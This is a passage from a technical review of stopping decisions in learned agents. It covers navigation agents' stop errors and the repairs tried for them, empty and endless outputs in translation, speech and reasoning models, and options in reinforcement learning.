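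One study compared three versions of the directions in 8,221 cases. The first version ended at the agent's current position, implying a stop. The second added an explicit sentence such as "This is your destination." The third included the next part of the original directions, so the agent should have taken one more step. The agent HAMT gave stopping an average probability of 0.65 when the stop was implied and 0.72 when it was explicit. An instruction to stop raised the probability by 0.36 compared with directions that called for another step. This effect was about equally strong on short and long routes.

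This is compatible with frequent stopping errors, partly because the experiment tests a single decision. The researchers forced the agent along the correct route and ignored any earlier attempt to stop. In an ordinary run, the agent could also have stopped too early, at any viewpoint before the last one, or taken a wrong turn. The experiment therefore excludes premature stops and lost agents, which together account for most of AlphaNav's failures.

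The response was also strong but imprecise. An increase of 0.36, to around 0.7, implies that HAMT assigned stopping a probability of roughly 0.3 when the directions called for another step. When the researchers told it to turn and walk on, it still assigned stopping a probability of about 0.19 on average. These probabilities overstate how often the agent would stop, because navigation agents usually take the most likely action. But they show that the agent often had trouble distinguishing the end of the route from the step before it.

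HAMT responded much less to the objects that directions mention. When Yang and colleagues told it to walk towards an object in view, the probability it gave to moving in roughly the right direction rose by only 0.07. An agent like this can react correctly to the word "stop" in "stop by the couch" without knowing which way the couch is. If it stays on the correct route, it may be able to work out when to stop just from reaching the end of the directions, but after a wrong turn it would have to notice that there is no couch.

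Yang and colleagues also compared HAMT with two older agents. The average probability of the correct action rose from 63% for the weakest of the three to 72% for the strongest when the instruction was to stop, but only from 11% to 12% when it was to walk towards an object.

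## What has made navigation agents stop better?

The Touchdown agent would have completed three times as many tasks if it had stopped perfectly, so researchers had good reason to work on stopping. Some researchers changed how the agent learns when to stop, some gave it better information about where it is, and others let it return to a place it had left. Most of the gains are a few percentage points, and part of a gain often comes from better navigation rather than better stopping.

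### A separate decision to stop

The agent in *Learning to Stop* uses one small network to decide whether to stop and another to decide where to go. At every step, the first network, the "stop indicator", outputs the probabilities of stopping and continuing. If it signals a stop, the episode ends. Otherwise the agent goes forward, except at intersections, where the second network, the "direction decider", selects whether to go forward, turn left or turn right. Both networks receive a summary of the directions and the images, along with the number of steps taken so far.

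Training minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

L = α L_direction + (1 − α) L_stop

L_direction = −Σₜ Σₖ qₜₖ log pₜₖ

L_stop = −Σₜ [oₜ log(1 − sₜ) + λ(1 − oₜ) log sₜ]

Here pₜₖ is the predicted probability of direction k at step t, and qₜₖ is 1 for the correct direction and 0 for the others. Similarly, sₜ is the predicted probability of stopping, and oₜ is 1 where the demonstration moves on and 0 where it stops. The factor λ gives extra weight to the stop label. On a 35-step route, a λ of 35 would make the one stop count as much as all the moves together.

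A larger λ makes the agent stop on weaker evidence. Suppose the demonstrations stop in a fraction p of the situations that the network cannot tell apart, and the network predicts stopping with probability s. The loss is lowest when the predicted odds of stopping, s/(1 − s), are λ times the true odds, p/(1 − p). With λ at 1, stopping is the more likely output only when p is above 50%, but with λ at 9, p only has to be above 10%.

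The researchers removed one feature at a time and measured task completion on Touchdown's development set.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Base agent, without the new module | 15.33% |
| Full module | 19.48% |
| Without a separate stop indicator | 15.40% |
| With direction choices at every step | 15.18% |
| Without extra weight on the stop label | 12.65% |

Separating the two decisions did not help by itself, since the agent did worse than the base agent without the extra weight. Using both separation and the extra weight did not help either when the direction decider had to act at every step. The gain of about four points appeared only when the agent had both features and the direction decider did not have to act at every step. With 1,391 tasks, chance alone could move each result by a point or two.

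On the test set, success weighted by edit distance (SED) rose from 9.45% for an earlier agent to 16.34% for the new agent with a stopping module, but much of this gain came from a stronger base agent. A mechanism that lets the agent focus on different parts of the directions as it walks raised the score to 13.62% on its own, and the stopping module added the other 2.72 points. The module also raised the scores of two older agents on the development set, by 1.92 and 2.68 points. It therefore probably helps, but by less than the full seven points.

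### Why moving the threshold gains so little

Giving the stop label extra weight in training has much the same effect as lowering the threshold at which the agent stops. That suits an agent that needs to stop more readily, as the Touchdown agent did, but AlphaNav already stopped too readily. Karim and colleagues gave AlphaNav's stop labels a weight of 4.64 during training, then corrected for the weight by subtracting ln 4.64 from the network's stopping score. Without this correction, the threshold of 0.9 would have acted like one of 0.66, and success would have been 52.1% instead of 53.3%.

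Choosing the best threshold for each building with hindsight gained only 1.1 points for the copy of AlphaNav that was also run with an oracle stop, or 6.0% of the 18.9 points gained with the oracle stop. When Karim and colleagues chose the best threshold for each episode, again with hindsight, success averaged 61.5% over the three copies, well below the 72.5% that the one copy reached with the oracle stop.

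If an agent scores the hallway outside the kitchen as high as the kitchen itself, no stopping threshold can separate them. AlphaNav stops when its stopping probability is above 0.9, and 56% of its decisions in that range were within 3 metres of the goal. Between 0.8 and 0.9, only 37% were, so an agent that also stopped in this range would be wrong there about 1.7 times as often as it was right.

These hindsight tests cover only thresholds up to 0.9, because the recorded paths end where the agent stopped. A higher threshold would let some agents that stopped too early keep going, but it would also cancel some correct stops.

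Better calibration does not solve this problem either. When AlphaNav stopped, its stopping probability averaged 0.955, but only 45% of those places were within 2 metres of the goal, the distance within which its training labels a place as a stop. Replacing each probability with the observed frequency of being that close would correct the probabilities. But as long as higher probabilities still map to higher frequencies, the places keep their order, and some threshold on the new scale produces the same stops as before.

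Karim and colleagues' stop-focused training could have changed the order because it retrained the network. They used a *focal loss*, which multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. This reduces the loss to a hundredth of its ordinary value when p is 0.9, but only to a quarter when p is 0.5, so training concentrates on the hard examples.

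Even so, the ranking of places by score hardly improved, which fits the unchanged success rate. The chance that a random place near the goal scores higher than a random place elsewhere rose from 89% to 91%.

Two other changes to AlphaNav helped more. The first was training on routes that included the agent's own mistakes, similar to student-forcing, with labels for both the direction and the stop, which raised success from 43.9% to 49.3%. The same amount of extra training on routes that the oracle walked raised it only to 44.0%, so the benefit came from seeing the places that mistakes lead to. Oracle success also rose, from 49.2% to 53.7%, which suggests that most of the gain came from finding the goal more often.

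The other change was to AlphaNav's memory of eight earlier images. Karim and colleagues made the agent keep a new image only after it had moved half a metre, so turning on the spot no longer pushed older images out. This added 3.3 points on average, while raising the stopping threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 added 0.9 points.

### Estimating progress

*Self-Monitoring Navigation Agent via Auxiliary Progress Estimation* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2019) added a "progress monitor" to a Room-to-Room agent to help it keep track of its place in the directions. At each step, the agent gives every word of the directions an attention weight, which determines how much that word influences the next move. The monitor uses these weights, the current images and the agent's memory to estimate progress. If the weights are mostly on the last sentence, the agent is probably near the end.

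The training target is based on distance. If the agent starts d₀ metres from the goal and is now dₜ metres away, the target is in effect

yₜ = (d₀ − dₜ)/d₀,

except that it is set to 1 within 3 metres of the goal. On a route that starts 12 metres away, the target is 0 at the start, 0.5 at 6 metres and −0.25 if the agent strays to 15 metres. Training gives equal weight to the squared error of this estimate and to the usual loss for choosing the next move.

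Room-to-Room counts a stop within 3 metres of the goal as a success, so a perfect monitor would output 1 exactly where stopping succeeds. However, the monitor's target measures distance to the goal, not how much of the directions the agent has completed. These two measures agree on Room-to-Room, where the reference routes are shortest paths, but not on the Room-for-Room routes that end where they began.

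Ma and colleagues averaged the attention weights over all their validation runs to check that the agent keeps its place in the directions. Attention moved steadily from the first words to the last in their agent, but not in an earlier design without the monitor. The two agents also differ in how they match images to words, so this comparison doesn't isolate the monitor's effect.

The new agent succeeded in 57% of episodes in new buildings, compared with 50% for the best earlier agent, Speaker-Follower. Its OSR was also seven points higher, at 70% against 63%. When the agents got close to the goal, the new one stopped successfully 81% of the time and Speaker-Follower 79%. With extra synthetic training data, both figures rose to 85%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from getting close to the goal more often.

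These results also depend on *beam search*, in which the agent compares several candidate routes before committing to one. The search ranks the routes by multiplying each action's probability by the monitor's estimate of progress. But a real robot would have to walk the candidate routes to see what is there. On the test set, the version with synthetic data had an SPL of 0.56 counting only the chosen route, and 0.02 counting everything the agent had explored.

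### Going back after a wrong move

Ma and colleagues also described a less demanding way to use the monitor. If the agent's estimated progress falls after a move, it steps back and tries the next most likely move.

*The Regretful Agent* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2019) replaced this fixed rule with a learned one. Its network turns the latest change in estimated progress into two weights, one for going forward and one for going back to the previous place. A small drop in the estimate therefore doesn't have to send the agent back.

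To avoid repeating the same mistake after going back, the agent stores the progress estimate for each place it has visited and assigns 1 to every unvisited place, which makes new places look promising. In the paper's illustration, the agent's current estimate is 0.29. The neighbouring places it has visited have estimates of 0.21 and 0.31, and the unvisited one has 1, so the agent goes there and its estimate rises to 0.52.

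Ma and colleagues reported gains of 5 points in SR and 8 in SPL over the best earlier agents that chose one action at a time. *Tactical Rewind* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced FAST, a search method that also moves one step at a time but uses information about the whole route to decide when to go back. Adding FAST to existing agents raised SPL by 6 points.

The test results that Zhao and colleagues collected allow a comparison with EnvDrop, an agent without backtracking.

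| Agent | Path length | OSR | SR | SR as a share of OSR | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regretful agent | 13.7 m | 56% | 48% | 86% | 0.40 |
| FAST | 22.1 m | 64% | 54% | 84% | 0.41 |
| EnvDrop | 11.7 m | 59% | 51% | 86% | 0.47 |

FAST came close to the goal most often, but once there it stopped no more reliably than EnvDrop. It also walked almost twice as far, which is why its SPL is lower despite its higher success rate. Backtracking lets an agent that has walked past the goal return to it, but only if the agent notices the mistake before it stops.

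### Choosing the endpoint afterwards

Zhao and colleagues let an existing agent finish its walk and then used another network to pick the endpoint. This network compares the directions with the images from every place on the path and estimates the probability that each place is the destination. Its task is easier than the walking agent's because it can compare all the places before choosing.

Ordinary demonstrations are poor training data for this network because they always end at the destination, so it could learn to pick the last place every time. Zhao and colleagues therefore built about 397,000 new Room-to-Room paths, including ones that pass the destination and continue.

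The method raised HOP's success rate in the validation buildings from 63.5% to 66.9%, closing 43% of the gap to its OSR. Success rose by 2 to 4 points for the four agents Zhao and colleagues tested there, but by only 1 or 2 points on the separate test set. The test figures are more reliable because the researchers had used the validation results to select the final version of their network.

The gain also depended on the training method. With an ordinary loss, HOP's success was 63.6%, almost the same as without the network. The full gain required a focal loss and a second loss that measures the overlap between the predicted and true endpoints. Both losses suit a task in which only a few places on each path are correct. Without extra training data from other buildings, success was 64.8%.

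This approach assumes that the episode continues after the agent's first stop, which signals that the agent has finished looking and is ready to review its path. This resembles the problem of the house seller who can return to earlier offers, except that the agent has to travel back to an earlier location.

Zhao and colleagues scored the result in two ways. In one, the agent walks from its original stop to the chosen place. This added about 0.8 metres to HOP's average path and left its SPL at 0.57. In the other, they cut the path off at the chosen place, as if the agent had stopped there, and SPL rose to 0.62. A robot could get the second score only on a repeat visit, with the first walk left out of the score.

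Like a retrospective oracle, the method can't correct a premature stop.

### Describing the scene before each action

Liu and colleagues built STOPWATCH to address the recognition problem they had diagnosed in agents that search for objects. Before each action, a perception model writes a short text listing the kinds of object in view and the estimated distance to the goal. A separate policy model reads this text together with the images and chooses the action.

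The text provides many more training examples than the stop action does, because a demonstration contains one stop but about 80 images, and the simulator's records supply a correct text for each image. The texts also name objects that were never goals in training, so the perception model can learn to recognize a vase even if no demonstration ends at one.

In the flower-vase episode where LightNav-0 turned away from the goal, the perception model reported from step 57 onward that the vase was within half a metre, and the policy stopped at step 60. The next table shows success rates for different versions of the system under the corrected rules, on goal categories that were not in the training set.

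| Text the policy receives | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 63.6% |
| Objects and distance, written by the policy itself | 50.7% |
| Distance only, from the separate model | 60.1% |
| Objects only, from the separate model | 68.7% |
| Objects and distance, from the separate model | 69.6% |
| Objects and distance, from the simulator's records | 91.6% |

The separate perception model added 6 points, almost all of them from the list of objects. Having one model both write the text and choose the action lowered success by 13 points. When the goal was in view, that model reported it 70% of the time, compared with 78% for the separate perception model. Describing the scene first therefore helps only if the description is good enough.

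Success would have risen by another 22 points if the text had been perfect. When Liu and colleagues corrected only the distance in cases where the model had rightly listed the goal, success rose to 78.6%. Correcting the list of objects as well added the other 13 points.

They also tried three general-purpose models as the source of the object list, with the same distance correction. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra detected 96% of visible goals and raised success to 81.4%, but each step took at least nine seconds instead of one. The smaller GPT-6 Luna detected 90% of visible goals, compared with 78% for the STOPWATCH perception model, yet success was lower, at 72.9%. Luna more often listed objects that were not in the simulator's records. These false detections, which can make an agent stop at the wrong object, lowered success more than the extra correct detections raised it.

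### Labels, perception and irreversibility

The repairs address different causes, and their gains are not directly comparable because the tasks and scores differ.

| Repair | What it addresses | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, weighted stop decision | Rare stop labels | 2.7 points of SED on the test set |
| Practice on the agent's own routes | Missing labels for places off the route | 5.4 points of SR, mostly from reaching the goal more often |
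| Progress monitor | Perception of progress through the directions | 7 points of SR, nearly all from reaching the goal more often |
| Scene description | Perception of the goal and its distance | 6 points of SR |
| Backtracking | Moves that an agent could not otherwise undo | 5 points of SR for the regretful agent |
| Choosing the endpoint afterwards | The finality of the stop action | 1 to 2 points of SR on the test set |
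| Best threshold per building | None of these causes | 1.1 points of SR, with hindsight |

Perception has the most room for improvement, at least in object search, where perfect scene descriptions would produce more than three times the gain that STOPWATCH's own descriptions do. Improving perception is also the most promising way to reduce premature stops, because extra weight on the stop label makes an agent stop more readily, and backtracking or choosing an endpoint afterward can only return the agent to places it has already visited.

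## Why did neural sequence models end too early or never end?

Like a navigation agent, a translation model can stop too early, before it has translated the whole sentence, or keep writing until an outside limit cuts it off. It chooses its EOS token from a vocabulary of perhaps 32,000, whereas a navigation agent chooses its stop action from a handful of alternatives. Unlike a robot, which walks one path, a translation program can also compare many candidate outputs of different lengths before it returns one, and this comparison favours short outputs.

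### One product for the whole output

A sequence model writes one token at a time. At each step it takes in the input x and everything it has written so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. EOS is one of these tokens. The probability of a whole output y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(EOS | x, y₁, …, yₘ)

Each token's probability is below 1, so each further token lowers the product. Suppose a translation has twenty tokens, including EOS, and the model gives each a probability of 0.8. The product is 0.8^20, or about 0.012. If the model gives EOS a probability of 0.02 at the first step, the empty output is more probable than the translation, even though the model gave the correct first word forty times the probability of EOS.

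This matters only when a program looks for the single most probable output. A program that drew outputs at random from the model would return an empty one just 2% of the time, because good translations of the sentence share most of the remaining probability.

### Searching harder makes it worse

The simplest way to generate an output is *greedy decoding*, which takes the most probable token at each step. In the example, it would choose the first word over EOS and then write the full translation. *Beam search* keeps several partial outputs. With a beam width of 10, it extends each unfinished output with every possible next token, keeps the ten most probable outputs, including any that already end in EOS, and repeats. The search finishes when the most probable output in the beam ends in EOS.

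A wider beam should find better outputs, but it can also keep the empty one. If the empty output stays in the beam after the first step, its probability remains at 0.02, while the probability of the twenty-token translation falls with every token and drops below 0.02 at the eighteenth. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) shows this happening with a real sentence about British rowers. The empty output ranked 622nd at the first step, so a narrower beam would have dropped it. By the third step, the empty output was already more probable than the correct translation.

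Murray and Chiang measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. When they widened the beam of their Russian–English system from 10 to 1,000, BLEU fell from 24.9 to 3.7. The outputs were less than a third of the correct length, and 37.3% of them were empty.

Even a beam of 1,000 covers only a tiny part of the possible outputs. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a search that is guaranteed to find the most probable output. It starts from the result of a beam search and then explores the alternatives. Because adding a token always lowers an output's probability, the search can abandon a partial output as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete output found so far. Stahlberg and Byrne tested it with an English-to-German translation model on 2,169 sentences.

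| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Empty outputs | Missed the most probable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 0% | 73.6% |
| Beam width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 0% | 57.7% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 51.8% | 0% |

One translation network's most probable output was empty for more than half of the sentences, and almost always for those longer than 40 tokens. In three other networks, it was empty for between 25.8% and 47.7% of sentences. Good translations therefore depended on what Stahlberg and Byrne called "just the right amount of beam search errors", in which the search missed the most probable output.

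Forbidding empty outputs doesn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required outputs to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many were only slightly longer than that. But when they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9, while ordinary beam search scored 37.0 on the same sentences. They could run this test on only about half of the sentences, which were easier than average. The model therefore ranks outputs well only when they are the same length.

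### Correcting for length

Search programs usually work with the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum. In the example, the translation scores 20 × ln 0.8, or −4.46, and the empty output scores ln 0.02, or −3.91. The higher score wins. Murray and Chiang compared two common corrections to the score s of an output with m tokens:

- Length normalization: s′ = s / m
- Word reward: s′ = s + γm

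With length normalization, the translation scores −0.22 and the empty output still scores −3.91. With a word reward γ of 0.1, the translation scores −2.46 and the empty output scores −3.81. Either correction is enough for the translation to win.

Murray and Chiang set the word reward γ by repeatedly translating about a thousand sentences, raising γ when the outputs were shorter than the human translations and lowering it when they were longer. The table shows the BLEU scores of their Russian–English system.

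| Correction | Beam width 10 | Beam width 100 | Beam width 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 23.3 | 3.7 |
| Length normalization | 26.2 | 26.3 | 25.3 |
| Tuned word reward | 26.5 | 26.5 | 25.7 |

Both corrections prevent nearly all the damage from a wide beam, but the wide beam still brings no benefit. The best γ varied from 0.35 to 1.20 across languages and beam widths, so a designer has to tune it for each system. On German–English, BLEU varied by more than 5 points as γ went from 0 to 1.2.

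The word reward has the opposite effect to the house seller's fee, because it encourages the program to continue. With γ at 0.7, any token with a probability above about 0.5 raises the score, so extending a long stretch of predictable text can keep raising the score. Such an output stops only if the model gives EOS a high probability in the right place.

Adjusting a threshold barely helped the navigation agent AlphaNav, because it often scored hallways as high as goals. A length correction helps translation more, because the model already ranks outputs of equal length well, but it works around the problem without fixing it. In Stahlberg and Byrne's tests, exact search with length normalization scored 36.4, slightly below the 37.0 of an ordinary beam search with no correction.

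### Why the empty output scores so well

*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) identifies two reasons why training doesn't push the probability of an immediate EOS close to zero, even though no sentence in the training data has an empty translation.

The first is *label smoothing*, a common training technique that makes a model less confident. It sets the correct token's target probability at 0.9 instead of 1 and spreads the other 0.1 over the rest of the vocabulary. In Shi and colleagues' German–English model, this lowered the average log-probability of a correct token from −0.40 to −0.51, a difference that adds up over a sentence. A twenty-word translation scores about −8.0 without smoothing, which is above the empty output's −8.94, but about −10.2 with smoothing, which is below the empty output's −9.41.

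Label smoothing explains only a small part of the problem. Using a beam width of 512, Shi and colleagues got empty outputs for 52.5% of 200 test sentences with smoothing and 43.0% without it.

The second reason is that sentences of every length end with the same token, EOS. A network scores a token by comparing the network's *hidden state*, the list of numbers that summarizes its work so far, with a fixed list of numbers for that token. Because EOS has to score highly at many different positions, it also gets some probability at the first position, where it never occurs in training. EOS was typically almost 4,000 times as probable there as the least likely word.

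To test this explanation, Shi and colleagues gave each sentence length its own EOS token, adding 512 tokens to the vocabulary. Empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. They did not apply label smoothing to the new tokens, but this can't explain much of the drop, because even without smoothing the ordinary EOS token was far too probable at the first position. The outputs were still about a quarter too short, so some of the bias remained. The new tokens would also be useless for lengths that never occur in training.

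The bias also depends on how predictable the correct length is. Shi and colleagues removed English–German training pairs in which the translation had an unusual length for its source sentence. In models trained without smoothing, this reduced empty outputs from 42.5% to 20.0%, and stricter filtering reduced them to 1.0%. When similar sentences in the training data end at many different lengths, the model spreads its EOS probability more widely, including to lengths that never appeared in training.

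### Speech that doesn't stop

Many speech synthesis models produce sound in short slices called frames and have a separate stop output instead of an EOS token. For each frame, the stop output gives a probability that the speech is over. These models don't score outputs by a product of probabilities, which would favour short ones, but stop labels are as rare as they are in navigation.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2018) warned in *Neural Speech Synthesis with Transformer Network* that having only one stop label for hundreds of other frames could cause "unstoppable inference". They reported solving this by giving the stop label five to eight times the normal weight in training. Pavlov, Abdurazakov and Bakashov (2026) describe the same failure in *GEPARD*, a technical report on their own speech model, with about one stop label in 150 frames. Without extra weight, the predicted stop probability settled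 at around 0.05 and never crossed the threshold of 0.5. They used a weight of 25, which raises the prediction above 0.5 wherever the true chance of stopping is above 1 in 26.

With that weight, the stop output became almost binary. The stop probability was between 0.0001 and 0.004 for 99.7% of the frames before the end, then jumped to 1 at the last frame. Pavlov and colleagues saw no point in adjusting the threshold because there were no intermediate values to separate.

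The model still kept going too long when the text was only one or two words long. In some of these failures, the stop output worked but fired several seconds late, after the rest of the network had left its speaking state. Pavlov and colleagues concluded that the main network was at fault. A stop output can use only the information in the hidden state, just as a navigation agent's decision to stop is limited by its perception.

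Speech models can also stop too early. *FeatherTTS* (2020) attributes early stops to the stop output of the speech model Tacotron 2 and replaces it with a rule. The network tracks its position in the list of speech sounds it has to pronounce, and stops once it passes the last one. The rule suits speech because the model reads its whole input in order, exactly once. A robot searching for a couch can't use this rule because it has no such list.

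### Outputs that never end

A text model can also fail to end because of the way a program picks its tokens. Suppose a model has only three tokens and at every step gives "a" a probability of 0.6, "b" 0.3 and EOS 0.1. A program that draws tokens according to these probabilities will write ten tokens on average, including EOS. The chance that it is still writing after t steps is 0.9^t, which approaches zero as t grows. But greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, "a", so it never ends.

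Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that this can happen with most common decoding methods. Their proof covers greedy decoding, beam search and two methods that draw tokens at random from a shortlist. Top-k sampling draws from the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

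The proof has two steps. First, if the probability of EOS never falls below some fixed positive amount ξ, the chance that the output has not ended after t steps is at most (1 − ξ)^t, so the model gives endless outputs a probability of zero. Welleck and colleagues show that this holds for any network whose hidden state stays within fixed bounds, as it does in many common designs. Second, they construct such a network in which EOS always scores lower than every other token. Any decoding method that excludes at least the lowest-ranked token will then never choose EOS, so its output is always endless, even though the model gives endless outputs a probability of zero.

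Welleck and colleagues also tested trained networks, since the constructed one is artificial. They gave simple recurrent networks the first ten tokens of sentences from Wikipedia and counted the continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sentence. Greedy decoding reached this limit in 12.35% of cases, and beam search did in 1.38% with a width of 2 and 0.25% with a width of 4, while sampling from the full vocabulary never reached it. A wider beam therefore makes endless outputs rarer, though in translation it makes empty outputs more common.

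The problem was worse in GPT-2, an early large language model. After further training on Wikipedia text, its smallest version reached a 500-token limit in 37.91% of cases with greedy decoding. Because this limit is lower, some of those outputs might have ended later.

Welleck and colleagues proposed two repairs. One is to keep EOS on the shortlist at every step, whatever its rank. This guarantees an ending for top-k and nucleus sampling, but the output can still repeat itself for a long time first. The other repair, which also works for greedy decoding and beam search, changes the model so that the probability of EOS can only rise:

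P(EOS at step t) = 1 − σ₀ × σ₁ × … × σₜ

The network computes each σ, but none can exceed 1 − ε, where ε is a small number the designer sets. With ε at 0.0025, the product of the σs must fall below one half within 277 steps. EOS is then more probable than all the other tokens together, so greedy decoding selects it.

With this change and this value of ε, none of GPT-2's outputs reached the limit. But its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token of real text, rose from 20.92 to 27.25. Some of this increase probably comes from the design, because the model cannot lower the probability of EOS again when a sentence could have ended but continues. The change works like a gradual step budget, which guarantees that the output ends but not that it ends in the right place.

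### Stuck in a loop

Endless outputs usually repeat themselves. In work by Welleck and colleagues, one unmodified network wrote "The One" over and over. Loops have become common again in reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave openly available reasoning models problems from a mathematics contest for high-school students. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it had trained on, looped in 4%. Harder problems caused more loops. The smaller model looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest third of the problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest third.

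Pipis and colleagues explain simply how imperfect learning can cause repetition. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training texts continue with the correct next step 70% of the time and with a restatement of a known fact 30% of the time. A model that can't tell which of five possible steps is correct will divide the 70% among them, giving each 14%. Restating the fact is then the most probable choice. This leaves the model in almost the same position as before, so it restates the fact again. Pipis and colleagues also found that the longer a repetition goes on, the more probability a model assigns to continuing it.

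A model in a loop like this resembles a navigation agent that has lost its way. The problem isn't that EOS scores too low, because the model has not finished the proof and ending there would be premature.

The usual remedies reduce looping without fixing its cause. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random, removed most loops in Pipis and colleagues' tests. But the smaller models still wrote much longer responses than their teacher, because they gave too little probability to the steps that make progress. Another remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens the model has already used. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that a penalty of 1.15 reduced loops in several cases. At 1.30, however, one model could no longer write working code, which has to reuse the same symbols. On one programming task, 22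 of its 30 outputs ran until they reached the maximum length.

It may be possible to catch loops before they start. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that most of the reasoning models it tested, including closed ones, repeat themselves severely. Typically, before a loop, the model writes a surge of sentences reflecting on its own work, and its hidden state changes in a way that a program can detect.

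### Training on whole outputs

Like a robot trained only on perfect routes, a sequence model usually learns from perfect examples and is never scored on a complete output of its own during training. Welleck and colleagues suspected this was one cause of endless outputs. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a translation model directly for a high expected BLEU score made the length problem disappear.

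*When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have* (2026) reports that a speech recognition model trained on correct transcripts remained confident after the last spoken word and often kept adding text. Training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores whole outputs, made its confidence drop sharply at that point. For recordings of up to eight tokens, the calibration error fell from 0.430 to 0.198. Calibration error covers more than the stopping decision, so the drop in confidence is more direct evidence of better stopping.

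### Learning without EOS

Training a model to predict EOS can also harm what it writes before it ends. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their training examples ended with EOS, then tested both on outputs longer than any in training. To assess what the models wrote separately from when they ended, they prevented the models from producing EOS and cut each output off at the right length. This resembles a prospective oracle stop in navigation.

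In the first task, models had to close nested brackets in the right order, in sequences about ten times longer than those in training. At three levels of difficulty, the models trained with EOS scored 60%, 68% and 68%, and those trained without it scored 86%, 98% and 96%.

The second task was SCAN, in which a model turns commands such as "walk left twice" into a list of actions. The table shows the share of completely correct outputs for an LSTM, which is a recurrent network, and a transformer. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, can look back at all earlier tokens directly.

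| Network and longest training output | Trained with EOS, ends by itself | Trained with EOS, correct length imposed | Trained without EOS, correct length imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 22 actions | 16% | 18% | 61% |
| LSTM, 30 actions | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Transformer, 22 actions | 0% | 53% | 58% |
| Transformer, 30 actions | 9% | 78% | 89% |

The transformers failed mainly because they ended in the wrong place. Imposing the correct length raised their success from 0% to 53% in one case and from 9% to 78% in the other. Imposing the length hardly helped the LSTM trained on up to 22 actions, but training it without EOS more than tripled its success, so learning to predict EOS had damaged its ability to output the correct actions.

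Newman and colleagues examined the LSTMs' hidden states to find the cause. In the bracket task, the networks trained with EOS arranged their hidden states by position in the sequence, although position doesn't affect which bracket comes next. Past the longest training length, the states moved outside the range the network had learned to handle. In SCAN, the hidden state got stuck once EOS had become the most probable token. With EOS blocked, the network repeated its last action or wrote unrelated ones.

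The benefit did not carry over reliably to real language. In German–English translation, training without EOS changed BLEU on long sentences by between −0.2 and +1.3 points. Newman and colleagues suggest that ordinary sentences contain other clues to their length, so a model may track length even when trained without EOS.

A model without EOS also needs something else to end its output. For the bracket task, Newman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the hidden state whether the sequence could end. It was right at least 92% of the time on the long sequences. The classifier is another form of the separate stop decision, but the researchers added it after the network had learned the task, so it could not distort what the network learned. They found no equally simple solution for SCAN or translation.

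### A countdown inside the network

The EOS score shows when a network stops, but the stopping time may be fixed much earlier. Dräger studied this in five small recurrent networks that copied a sequence of eight symbols two, three or four times and then produced EOS. Their hidden states contained the number of steps remaining. A network with two copies left to make was in almost the same state whether it had started with three or four.

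To test whether the networks used this information, Dräger changed it. From one set of sequences, he worked out how the hidden state differs between having n copies left and having n − 1. He then applied that change to new sequences at the moment a copy ended, without altering the network. In 94.4% of the new sequences, the network copied every remaining symbol correctly and ended exactly one copy early. When he fitted the change to mismatched pairs of sequences instead, no output was completely correct. The hidden state therefore helps determine when the network stops.

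A second type of network, a linear state space model, solved the same task differently. Its hidden state consists of many rotating components, whose effects on the EOS score cancel out during copying and line up near the end. When Dräger scrambled the angles between them, the network still copied almost every symbol correctly but stopped at the intended step less than 5% of the time. A method for reading the countdown in one kind of network may therefore not work in another.

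These networks had only 128 hidden units, and the input specified how many copies to make. Every sequence had eight symbols, so the experiment can't show whether the networks counted copies or single steps. There is some evidence of counting in larger models. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier study of translation in which one hidden unit counted the source words, then counted back down as the network wrote the translation. The probability of EOS rose sharply as the count returned to zero.

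A countdown works only if the network can estimate the length of the output before it starts. That is possible for copying and roughly so for translation, but a robot searching an unfamiliar house doesn't know how many steps remain. It has to recognize the end when it gets there, which Dräger's networks never had to do.

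## How does an agent decide to end a sub-task?

An EOS token ends the whole output, and a stop action ends the whole episode. A robot on its way to the kitchen also has to end smaller pieces of behaviour, such as leaving the room it starts in, and it still has somewhere to go after each one. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced *options* for such pieces of behaviour. The option of leaving the room has three parts:

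- The *initiation set*, where the option can start, contains all the positions inside the room.
- The *sub-policy* chooses the moves towards the doorway.
- The *termination function* β, the probability of ending in each state, is 0 inside the room and 1 at the doorway.

An option can also end without succeeding. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can start docking with its battery charger only when the charger is in sight. The option ends when the robot has docked or loses sight of the charger.

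When an option ends, a *policy over options* picks the next one. Sutton and colleagues treat each individual action as an option that lasts one time step, so this policy can choose between crossing a room and taking one step to the left.

### An ending the agent can repair

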